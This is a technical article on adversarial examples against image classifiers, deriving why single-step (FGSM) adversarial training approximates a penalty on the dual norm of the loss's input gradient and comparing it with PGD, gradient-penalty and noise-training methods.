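# Single-step adversarial training as a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient

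## Adversarial examples, single-step attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine learning model misclassify it. The alteration can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such altered inputs during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The form that needs the least computation, single-step adversarial training, builds each altered input from one gradient computation. According to a line of theory that goes back to the same 2014 paper, when the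 alterations are small, single-step adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the model's error changes with its input.

### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier takes an input x, the list of an image's pixel values, and assigns a probability to each possible class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true class y, where θ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

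Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The input gradient, written g, measures how the loss responds to each pixel value when the weights are held fixed. CIFAR-10 is a widely used dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so g has 3,072 entries, one per input value, while the weight gradient of a typical network for the same task has millions.

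For a three-pixel image with input gradient g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2), brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.006, while brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.003. An attacker who wants to raise the loss would therefore brighten the first and third pixels and darken the second. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure that computes the weight gradient, can also compute the input gradient. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) state in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that the two gradients take a similar amount of computation.

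### Norms and the perturbation budget

A norm measures the size of a vector, and three norms are common in this literature. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is 1.1 for the vector (0.6, −0.3, 0.2). The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which for the same vector is √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, here 0.6.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size, in a chosen norm, that the attacker's change δ may have. The perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this ball is a box, since each pixel value may change by up to ε independently of the others.

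Most experiments on CIFAR-10 use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 of the original levels. Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 for the same budget. Budgets in different norms are not comparable. For example, shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

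Two reference points help in choosing ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255, because 8-bit storage discards them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that an ε above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could classify correctly. The values in use lie between these two and vary a good deal by dataset. For MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, 0.25 and 0.3 are usual.

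### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the form that most later work adopts:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that worst loss is small. If the trainer really made the whole expression tiny, no perturbation within the budget could do much harm, whatever method the attacker used.

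In practice, nobody solves the inner problem exactly, because a deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input. The trainer instead runs an attack to find a δ that gives a fairly high loss, then updates the weights on x + δ as though it were an ordinary training example. Mądry and colleagues justify this update by Danskin's theorem, under which the weight gradient of a smooth loss at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

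An attack that only approximately maximizes the loss underestimates the worst-case loss, so training against a weak attack reduces a lower bound on that loss. The bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding inputs with high loss.

### One gradient step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the input across the whole perturbation ball. On that assumption the best use of an ℓ∞ budget is to move every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

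x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The attacker runs the image through the network, backpropagates the loss to the pixels, keeps only the signs of the gradient entries, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. For the three-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.11. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient entry is a third of the size. With an ℓ2 budget, the corresponding single step is g rescaled to length ε.

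Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the assumption that one gradient describes the entire ball. It works as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the perturbation ball.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the ball, which for an ℓ∞ budget means clipping any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original.
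5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Seven steps of size 2 can cover a distance of 14, so the attack can reach the boundary of the box and then change direction. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can adjust if it changes along the way, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point.

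That flexibility requires more computation, because each PGD step needs a new forward and backward pass through the network. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give a finer estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. An ordinary training iteration takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and an attack step takes about as much as two, because the attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. For training only on perturbed images, those two figures give the following amounts of computation.

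| Training method | Gradient computations per weight update | Approximate cost in forward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 |
| FGSM | 2 | 5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 17 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 23 |

The recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues actually used had ten steps and a more elaborate loss that also compares predictions on clean and perturbed images. It came to 27 forward passes, nine times the compute of ordinary training. The only appeal of FGSM training is that, by either way of counting, it takes at most twice as much compute as ordinary training.

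### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. A better attack might succeed on images where this one fails, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst perturbation within that budget.

A network's measured adversarial accuracy depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same weights and the same perturbation budget for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

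Accuracy against the attack used in training is an especially poor measure of robustness, because training has tuned the weights against that attack. In some single-step runs, accuracy against PGD collapses while the network still resists FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Even a short PGD attack can fail to reveal this. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded robust accuracy of 86% under three-step PGD for a network that ten-step PGD broke.

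Longer PGD attacks also miss some adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of these failures to the fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the predicted class approaches 1 and the input gradient shrinks until it rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack to guard against such cases. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two other kinds of attack, one of which uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published defences, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the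 drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack has since become a standard test, and a robustness figure based on FGSM alone is weak evidence.

### Single-step training since 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM partly in order to make adversarial training affordable, because earlier attacks had relied on a slow general-purpose optimiser. Their training objective gave equal weight to the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM-perturbed copy:

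½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

They recomputed the perturbations throughout training as the network changed. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained a network on inputs with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. This noise was as large as the FGSM perturbation in every pixel, so the benefit came from the direction of the FGSM perturbation. But the test used the same attack as the training, so the 17.9% is little evidence of how the network would perform against stronger attacks.

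Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD, a stronger attack, and for some years the field regarded the method as a dead end. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, revived it with a small change. Their version starts at a random point in the perturbation ball, takes one signed gradient step, and clips the result. With a step of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack after about 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training, with the same engineering shortcuts, reached 51% in 69 minutes. The paper calls the two methods equally effective, which slightly overstates the result, since PGD training was five percentage points more accurate.

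*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods, most of them single-step, and compared them on the same networks with the same training schedule and no extra data. On CIFAR-10, the strongest multi-step method scored 50.5% under AutoAttack after 7,027 seconds of training. The best single-step methods came within a percentage point of that in well under half the time. They all add something to the basic step, such as a better starting point or an extra term in the loss. Plain FGSM training scored 37.3%, and even that overstates its robustness, because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images and so hides any later collapse. Researchers are still developing single-step variants, with Pan's paper and *SORA* (2026) among the recent examples.

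Single-step adversarial training can produce either a robust network or a vulnerable one, depending largely on the perturbation budget ε. Mądry and colleagues observed that for smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear across the ball that FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that, to first order in ε, training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty on the input gradient, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's (the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget). This raises the question of whether training on one-step perturbations is only a penalty on the input gradient, and for which budgets.

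## Deriving the gradient penalty from single-step adversarial training

The first half of the derivation shows that, for a small budget ε, training on one-step perturbations and training with a gradient penalty minimise nearly the same quantity. The second half shows that the two methods also move the weights in nearly the same direction. This needs a separate proof because the trainer treats the perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the weights.

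### From the Taylor expansion to the dual norm

Hold the weights fixed and write L(x) for the loss at an input x with its true label. If the loss is smooth near x, its Taylor expansion for a small change δ is

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g · δ + a remainder of order ε²

The dot product g · δ multiplies each entry of the input gradient by the change in the corresponding pixel and sums the results. Halving the budget ε halves this dot product and quarters the remainder, so the first-order approximation drops the remainder, which hardly matters for small enough ε.

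Since L(x) does not depend on δ, the attacker now only has to make g · δ as large as possible subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Writing δ = εv, where v has norm at most 1, takes ε out of the problem and leaves the maximum of g · v over all such v. That maximum is the definition of the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*. Hence

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖\*

This holds for any norm used to limit the attacker's perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state it as a lemma and point out that the dual norm appears only because the attacker can fit every coordinate of the perturbation to the gradient. The contributions of the pixels then add up, whereas those of a random perturbation would mostly cancel.

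For the ℓp norms, Hölder's inequality turns the definition into a formula. The ℓp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the inequality is

g · δ ≤ ‖g‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof starts from the inequality ab ≤ a^q/q + b^p/p, which holds for any non-negative a and b, with equality exactly when a^q = b^p. Setting aᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖q and bᵢ = |δᵢ|/‖δ‖p and summing over all coordinates makes the right-hand side 1/q + 1/p = 1. Multiplying both sides by ‖g‖q‖δ‖p gives Hölder's inequality. So no perturbation in the ball can raise the linearised loss by more than ε‖g‖q.

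The equality condition also gives the perturbation that reaches this limit. Each δᵢ must have the same sign as gᵢ, and |δᵢ|^p must be proportional to |gᵢ|^q. Scaling to use the whole budget gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖q)^(q−1)

Substituting this back shows that δ meets both requirements. Because (q−1)p = q, the sum of |δᵢ|^p is ε^p, so δ lies on the edge of the ball. The product g · δ equals ε times Σ|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖q^(q−1), which is ε‖g‖q.

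Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the same formula using Lagrange multipliers and wrote the exponent as 1/(p−1), which equals q−1. They differentiated the ℓp norm of the perturbation, which works directly for p strictly between 1 and ∞, and obtained the cases p = 1 and p = ∞ as limits.

### The optimal perturbation for p = 1, 2 and ∞

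With an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1 and the exponent q−1 is 0. Every nonzero gradient entry then contributes only its sign, and the formula becomes FGSM. With an ℓ2 budget, the exponent is 1, so the perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and every ratio below the largest shrinks to zero when raised to this exponent. In the limit, the perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient entry, by ε in the direction of that entry's sign.

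The formula gives the following values for g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, with ℓ4 as an intermediate case.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of g | Optimal perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 0.300 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.030 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 0.320 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.032 |
| ℓ4 | ℓ4/3: 0.370 | (0.093, −0.065, 0.051) | 0.037 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 0.450 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.045 |

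The rise gets larger down the table because, for the same ε, each ball contains the one above it. The difference is modest with three pixels but can be very large with thousands.

The formula printed for the ℓ1 case in Lyu and colleagues' paper omits the absolute value and the sign, so it adds the full budget to the pixel with the largest signed gradient entry. This is correct for the gradient in the table, but not for g = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.05). There the formula brightens the second pixel, for a predicted rise in loss of 0.010, while darkening the first would give 0.030.

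*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) builds a single-step training method on the general formula. The method chooses p separately for each training image according to how concentrated the image's gradient is in a few pixels. It adds a small constant to the absolute gradient entries before applying the formula. When p is above 2, the formula's exponent lies between 0 and 1, so without the constant a tiny change in an entry near zero would cause a large change in the perturbation.

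### The weight of the penalty

Suppose the trainer gives weight a to the loss on the clean input and weight 1−a to the loss on the perturbed one. To first order, the objective is

a L(x) + (1−a) L(x + δ) ≈ a L(x) + (1−a) [L(x) + ε‖g‖\*] = L(x) + (1−a) ε‖g‖\*

The clean loss keeps its full weight, and the penalty has weight (1−a)ε. Training on perturbed inputs alone (a = 0) gives the penalty weight ε. The equal mix that Goodfellow and colleagues used (a = 1/2) gives it weight ε/2, as in Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. For FGSM in the example above, the penalty adds 0.0225 to the loss.

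Two FGSM training runs with ε = 8/255 can therefore apply penalties that differ by a factor of two if only one mixes in clean inputs. Training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs at budget ε has the same first-order penalty as training on perturbed inputs alone at budget ε/2. The second-order term of the expansion is twice as large for the mix because it perturbs inputs twice as far.

### Why the weight updates agree

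Two functions can be close in value and still have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000θ) to a loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by as much as 1. Since gradient descent uses only slopes, the approximation above does not yet show that the two training methods behave alike.

The perturbation δ depends on the weights through g. In adversarial training, the trainer holds δ fixed when taking the weight gradient of L(x + δ). With an explicit penalty, the trainer differentiates ‖g‖\* and accounts for the full dependence of g on the weights. Adversarial training therefore seems to leave out part of the gradient.

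To compare the two, start with the penalty. If one gradient entry gᵢ changes slightly, the norm ‖g‖q changes at the rate sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ|/‖g‖q)^(q−1). That expression is the optimal perturbation divided by ε. By the chain rule,

weight gradient of ε‖g‖q = Σ δᵢ · (weight gradient of gᵢ)

For adversarial training, take the weight gradient of the loss and expand it as a function of the input, with δ frozen:

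weight gradient of L(x + δ) = weight gradient of L(x) + Σ δᵢ · (rate at which the weight gradient of L changes with xᵢ) + terms of order ε²

For a smooth loss, differentiating by the weights and then by pixel i gives the same result as differentiating by pixel i, which produces gᵢ, and then by the weights. The two sums are therefore identical, and the updates agree up to terms of order ε². If a share a of the inputs is clean, both sums are multiplied by 1−a.

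The linear loss L = w · x is a simple example of this. Its input gradient is w, so the FGSM perturbation is δ = ε · sign(w) and the added loss is w · δ = ε‖w‖₁. If we hold δ fixed and differentiate w · δ with respect to w, we get ε · sign(w), which is also the derivative of ε‖w‖₁.

Freezing δ does not change the gradient at first order, by the envelope theorem. It omits the change in loss caused by δ moving with the weights. But δ maximises the linearised loss over the ball, and the ball does not depend on the weights, so a small movement of δ along the edge of the ball leaves g · δ unchanged to first order. With an ℓ2 budget, δ is parallel to g and can only rotate, so its movement is perpendicular to g. With an ℓ∞ budget, δ does not move until some gradient entry changes sign.

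Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on the FGSM objective cannot account for how the attacker will react to a change in the weights. This is correct, but to first order that reaction can be ignored except where an entry of the input gradient crosses zero. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, argued that the omitted term, which represents the effect of the weights on the perturbation, is generally not zero when the best perturbation lies on the edge of the allowed set, and that two earlier methods had dropped it only as an approximation. This is mistaken for a smooth fixed ball and an exact maximiser, because the loss gradient at the maximum is perpendicular to the edge and the maximiser can move only along the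 edge, so the product of the gradient and that movement is zero.

This derivation assumes a smooth loss. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the input gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and an explicit gradient penalty jumps with it. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes these jumps, which occur in both the inputs and the weights, and argues that training on batches of examples keeps them from causing much trouble in practice. Because of the jumps, the expansion behind the equivalence holds exactly as written only if the perturbation is too small to switch any unit.

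### When several perturbations tie

The formulas so far assume a single best perturbation. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, this holds unless g is zero. With an ℓ∞ budget, several perturbations tie whenever an entry of g is zero, because the attacker gains nothing from moving that pixel either way. With an ℓ1 budget, they tie when two entries of g share the largest absolute value. Wherever there is a tie, the dual norm has no ordinary gradient, just as |t| has none at t = 0.

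Danskin's theorem covers such cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version for functions that are convex in the variable the trainer adjusts. In that version, the subgradients, or valid slopes at a kink, are the gradients at all the tied maximisers and all their weighted averages. The dual norm is convex in g, so its subgradients are the tied perturbations, divided by ε, and their weighted averages. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) states that the worst-case loss itself is differentiable if the maximiser is unique, and that otherwise only a subgradient is guaranteed.

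A step against a subgradient does not always lower the loss. For example, a loss with two weights might have a clean value of θ₁ and a single input gradient entry, 20θ₂. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ₂ = 0, raising and lowering the pixel give the same loss. If the attack raises the pixel, the weight gradient is (1, 2), and a gradient descent step of 0.01 lowers θ₁ by 0.01 and θ₂ by 0.02. The worst-case loss then rises by −0.01 + 0.04 = 0.03. Averaging the gradients for the two tied perturbations gives (1, 0), and a descent step of the same size with this gradient lowers the worst-case loss by 0.01.

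Latorre and colleagues made this point about adversarial training in general in 2023. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that they showed an update computed from a single worst-case example can increase the robust loss, because the best direction depends on all the worst-case examples. They proposed an algorithm that approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite set of adversarial examples. The gradient at an exact maximiser is therefore guaranteed to give a direction of descent only when the maximiser is unique, although Danskin's theorem is commonly read as guaranteeing this for any exact maximiser.

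Exact ties cause little trouble for FGSM. Standard software sets sign(0) to 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged. Zero is the midpoint of the tied perturbations, so it gives a valid subgradient. Near-ties matter more. If θ₂ in the example were 0.001, the best perturbation would be unique and the gradient would exist, but the same step of 0.01 would overshoot the kink and raise the worst-case loss by 0.026. Smaller steps in the weights fix this. An explicit ℓ1 penalty has the same problem, so near-ties are no reason to expect the two methods to differ.

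### The ℓp family of penalties

Lyu and colleagues were the first to state the result for general p. They linearised the inner maximisation of the min-max problem, inserted the optimal perturbation and obtained the objective L(x) + ε‖g‖q. In practice they trained on the perturbed inputs x + δ, with δ from the general formula, instead of computing the penalty. They regarded FGSM as the p = ∞ case.

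They preferred p = 2. They argued that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is an unnatural penalty because it treats directions in input space unequally, and that the ℓ∞ norm acts only on the largest entry. This argument is reasonable if the aim is better accuracy on ordinary test images, but weaker if the aim is to resist an ℓ∞ attacker. That attacker's budget is also unequal across directions, because the corners of the box lie much further from the centre than the middles of its faces.

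Lyu and colleagues mostly tested accuracy on ordinary images. On MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 0.94% of the test images when trained without perturbations and 0.78% when trained with ℓ2 perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had first reported 0.84% with FGSM, but reached about 0.78% after enlarging the network and changing the rule for when to stop training. With a convolutional network, ℓ2 training led to 39 errors on the 10,000 test images and ℓ∞ training led to 41. Neither comparison gives much reason to choose one norm over the other. To measure robustness, Lyu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the maxout network's error was 2.42% without ℓ2 training and 1.29% with it. Noise is a far weaker test than an attack, so these figures give little information about adversarial robustness.

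For p = 2, Lyu and colleagues also worked out the next term of the expansion. Write H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The second-order expansion is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₂ + ½ δᵀHδ

To simplify the last term they used the form of the cross-entropy loss, L = −log y, where y is the probability of the true class. Differentiating twice gives

H = ggᵀ − (1/y) · (matrix of second derivatives of y)

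They dropped the second part, which is called the Gauss–Newton approximation. With δ = εg/‖g‖₂, the remaining part gives ½ε²‖g‖₂², which equals ½ε² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ggᵀ. They then replaced ggᵀ with H again to get ½ε² times the trace of H. To second order, this is the average rise in loss from adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to every pixel. On this account, ℓ2 adversarial training contains training with Gaussian noise as its second-order part.

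The step uses the Gauss–Newton approximation twice, once in each direction, and the approximation can be poor for a single image even in a simple model. In a two-class logistic regression with weight vector w, the true Hessian is y(1−y) wwᵀ, where y is the predicted probability of the true class, whereas ggᵀ is (1−y)² wwᵀ. When y is 0.9, the correct factor is 0.09 and the approximate one is 0.01. When y is 0.1, the correct factor is still 0.09, but the approximate one is 0.81. The approximation is also never negative, so it cannot describe a loss that curves downwards along the gradient.

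The errors cancel on average if labels occur with exactly the probabilities the network predicts. Averaged over the labels, the dropped part then becomes the second derivative of the sum of all class probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. In the logistic example, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The link to Gaussian noise therefore holds on average for a well-calibrated classifier, but it is unreliable for individual images.

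### Adversarial training as a finite difference

Ororbia and colleagues approached the equivalence from the side of the penalty. Their framework, DataGrad, allows any number of penalties on input gradients, each with its own loss and its own weight. With a single penalty function R of weight λ, the objective is

L(x) + λR(g)

The weight gradient of R(g) involves second derivatives of the loss, once by the weights and once by the input. The full matrix of these would be very expensive to compute, but the update needs only its product with one vector, namely v, the gradient of R with respect to g. That product is the rate at which the weight gradient of the loss changes when the input moves along v. A finite difference estimates it:

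weight gradient of R(g) ≈ [weight gradient of L(x + φv) − weight gradient of L(x)] / φ

Here φ is a small step size. When R is the ℓ1 norm, v is sign(g), so x + φv is the FGSM example with budget φ. Collecting terms, the whole update is

(1 − λ/φ) · (weight gradient of L(x)) + (λ/φ) · (weight gradient of L(x + φv))

This is the update for a mix of clean and perturbed inputs. The share of perturbed inputs, 1−a, is λ/φ, so the penalty weight is λ = (1−a)φ, as above. Setting λ = φ removes the clean term and leaves pure FGSM training, and λ = φ/2 gives the equal mix.

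An FGSM update with budget ε is exactly the update for an ℓ1 gradient penalty in which a finite difference over a distance ε replaces the derivative. How far the two methods differ therefore depends on the accuracy of the finite difference, which is determined by how much the weight gradient's rate of change varies between x and x + δ. Ororbia and colleagues concluded that earlier adversarial training methods were actually optimising the DataGrad objective. That holds to the extent that the finite difference is accurate, but Goodfellow and colleagues had used steps as large as 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

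DataGrad also has separate settings for the strength of the penalty, λ, and the distance over which the slope is measured, φ. In ordinary single-step adversarial training, ε controls both. Ororbia and colleagues searched over λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and φ from 0.005 to 0.1, so λ/φ could be as high as 20. The clean gradient would then have a weight of −19, which no mix of clean and perturbed inputs can produce. DataGrad can therefore combine a strong penalty with an accurate estimate of the slope, whereas in ordinary single-step training a stronger penalty requires a longer step, which makes the estimate less accurate.

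The computation is about the same either way, since each DataGrad update takes two forward and two backward passes.

### Plain and squared penalties

Penalties on the input gradient are much older than adversarial examples. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun first presented double backpropagation in 1991 as a way to improve accuracy on new data. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the network's outputs, and added a term to the training objective to enforce this. Etmann writes the objective as L(x) + λ‖g‖₂². The method is called double backpropagation because it backpropagates once to obtain g, then again through that calculation to find how the penalty depends on the weights.

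Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify double backpropagation with the ℓ2 case of their result. Both use the ℓ2 norm, but the derivation from a fixed budget gives the plain norm ‖g‖₂, while double backpropagation penalises its square. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) instead penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of each network output. The derivation above does not cover that penalty either, because it concerns the gradient of the loss.

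A squared norm does arise if the attacker faces a price instead of a limit. Suppose that a perturbation may have any size but costs the attacker ‖δ‖²/(2c), where c is a positive constant. To first order, the attacker maximises

g · δ − ‖δ‖²/(2c)

The largest value of g · δ for a perturbation of size r is r‖g‖\*, so we then choose r to maximise r‖g‖\* − r²/(2c). The maximum is (c/2)‖g‖\*², reached at r = c‖g‖\*. Finlay and Oberman (2019) derived the squared penalty this way in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. They argued that a hard limit on perturbation size can miss an attack that would succeed with a slightly larger perturbation, which a quadratic penalty on size would still allow.

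They also allowed for curvature. If C is the largest value that the second derivative of the loss takes in any direction and at any input, the attacker's gain is at most

(c/2) · ‖g‖\*² / (1 − cC), provided that c < 1/C

This is an upper bound, whereas the first-order result is an approximation. If c exceeds 1/C, the bound fails because the loss might rise faster than the penalty on perturbation size, so that ever larger perturbations keep increasing the objective. For the hard limit, Finlay and Oberman give the plain dual norm, but their text misprints the penalty weight as one over the budget instead of the budget.

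Penalizing the squared norm instead of the plain norm gives more weight to training examples with steeper gradients. The derivative of (c/2)‖g‖\*² is c‖g‖\* times the derivative of ‖g‖\*, so each example's contribution to the update grows with its own gradient norm. The squared penalty therefore mainly reduces the steepest gradients and has little effect on those that are already small. The plain penalty gives the derivative of ‖g‖\* the same weight for every example with a nonzero gradient. For instance, the plain penalty is the same whether two examples have gradient norms of 1 and 1 or 0 and 2, but the squared norms add up to 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

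With the cross-entropy loss, the largest gradients often belong to images that the network misclassifies. In a two-class logistic regression, the input gradient is proportional to 1−y, where y is the probability of the true class. An image with y = 0.1 has a gradient nine times as large as one with y = 0.9, and a squared penalty 81 times as large. Lyu and colleagues considered this dependence on the prediction an advantage, because the penalty shrinks for images that the network already classifies confidently.

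Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a perturbation that falls on the squared side of this distinction. They added a multiple of the raw gradient, δ = cg, and differentiated through it so that training could take the attacker's reaction into account. This regularised less than FGSM did, and they suggested that such examples may be less difficult. To first order, the procedure penalises c‖g‖₂². Freezing the perturbation would instead give the update for (c/2)‖g‖₂², half that penalty. Freezing makes a first-order difference here because the raw gradient is the best response to a quadratic cost, rather than the best point in a fixed ball, so the envelope theorem applies to the gain after subtracting that cost.

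Squared penalties can also be approximated by finite differences. Finlay and Oberman approximate ‖g‖₂² by the square of [L(x + hd) − L(x)]/h, where d is the gradient direction scaled to length 1 and h is a small step. They hold d constant when differentiating with respect to the weights, which the envelope argument justifies. This needs only ordinary backpropagation, and they found it about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. For ℓ∞ attacks, they replace d with the signs of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. This estimates ‖g‖₁²/N, so values of λ are not directly comparable between the two versions.

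### Why random noise has a weaker effect

Training on randomly perturbed inputs is older still and also has an equivalent penalty. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) considered noise with mean zero and variance η² in each input, independent across inputs. The first-order term in the Taylor expansion is g · ξ, where ξ is the noise, and it averages to zero because each ξᵢ does. The leading effect of the noise on the average loss therefore comes from the second-order term and is proportional to η².

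In the table's example, where g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05), if each of the three pixels moves up or down by 0.1 at random, there are eight equally likely combinations of signs. One is the FGSM perturbation, which has a predicted rise in loss of 0.045, and the opposite combination has a predicted fall of the same size. Four of the eight raise the loss and four lower it, and the average change is zero. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the chance of drawing the FGSM combination is negligible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that noise is an inefficient defence because in many cases it makes the input no harder to classify, or even easier.

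For a squared-error loss, Bishop found that the second-order term has two parts. The first is the sum of the squared first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The second multiplies second derivatives of the outputs by the difference between output and target, and it can be negative. He showed that the second part vanishes, to the order considered, at the minimum of the total error, because there the outputs equal the average target for each input. The remaining part is a standard smoothness penalty called a Tikhonov regulariser. The argument assumes a very large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach that minimum. It shows that the two objectives have the same minimiser, which is a weaker result than the agreement of individual weight updates derived above for adversarial training.

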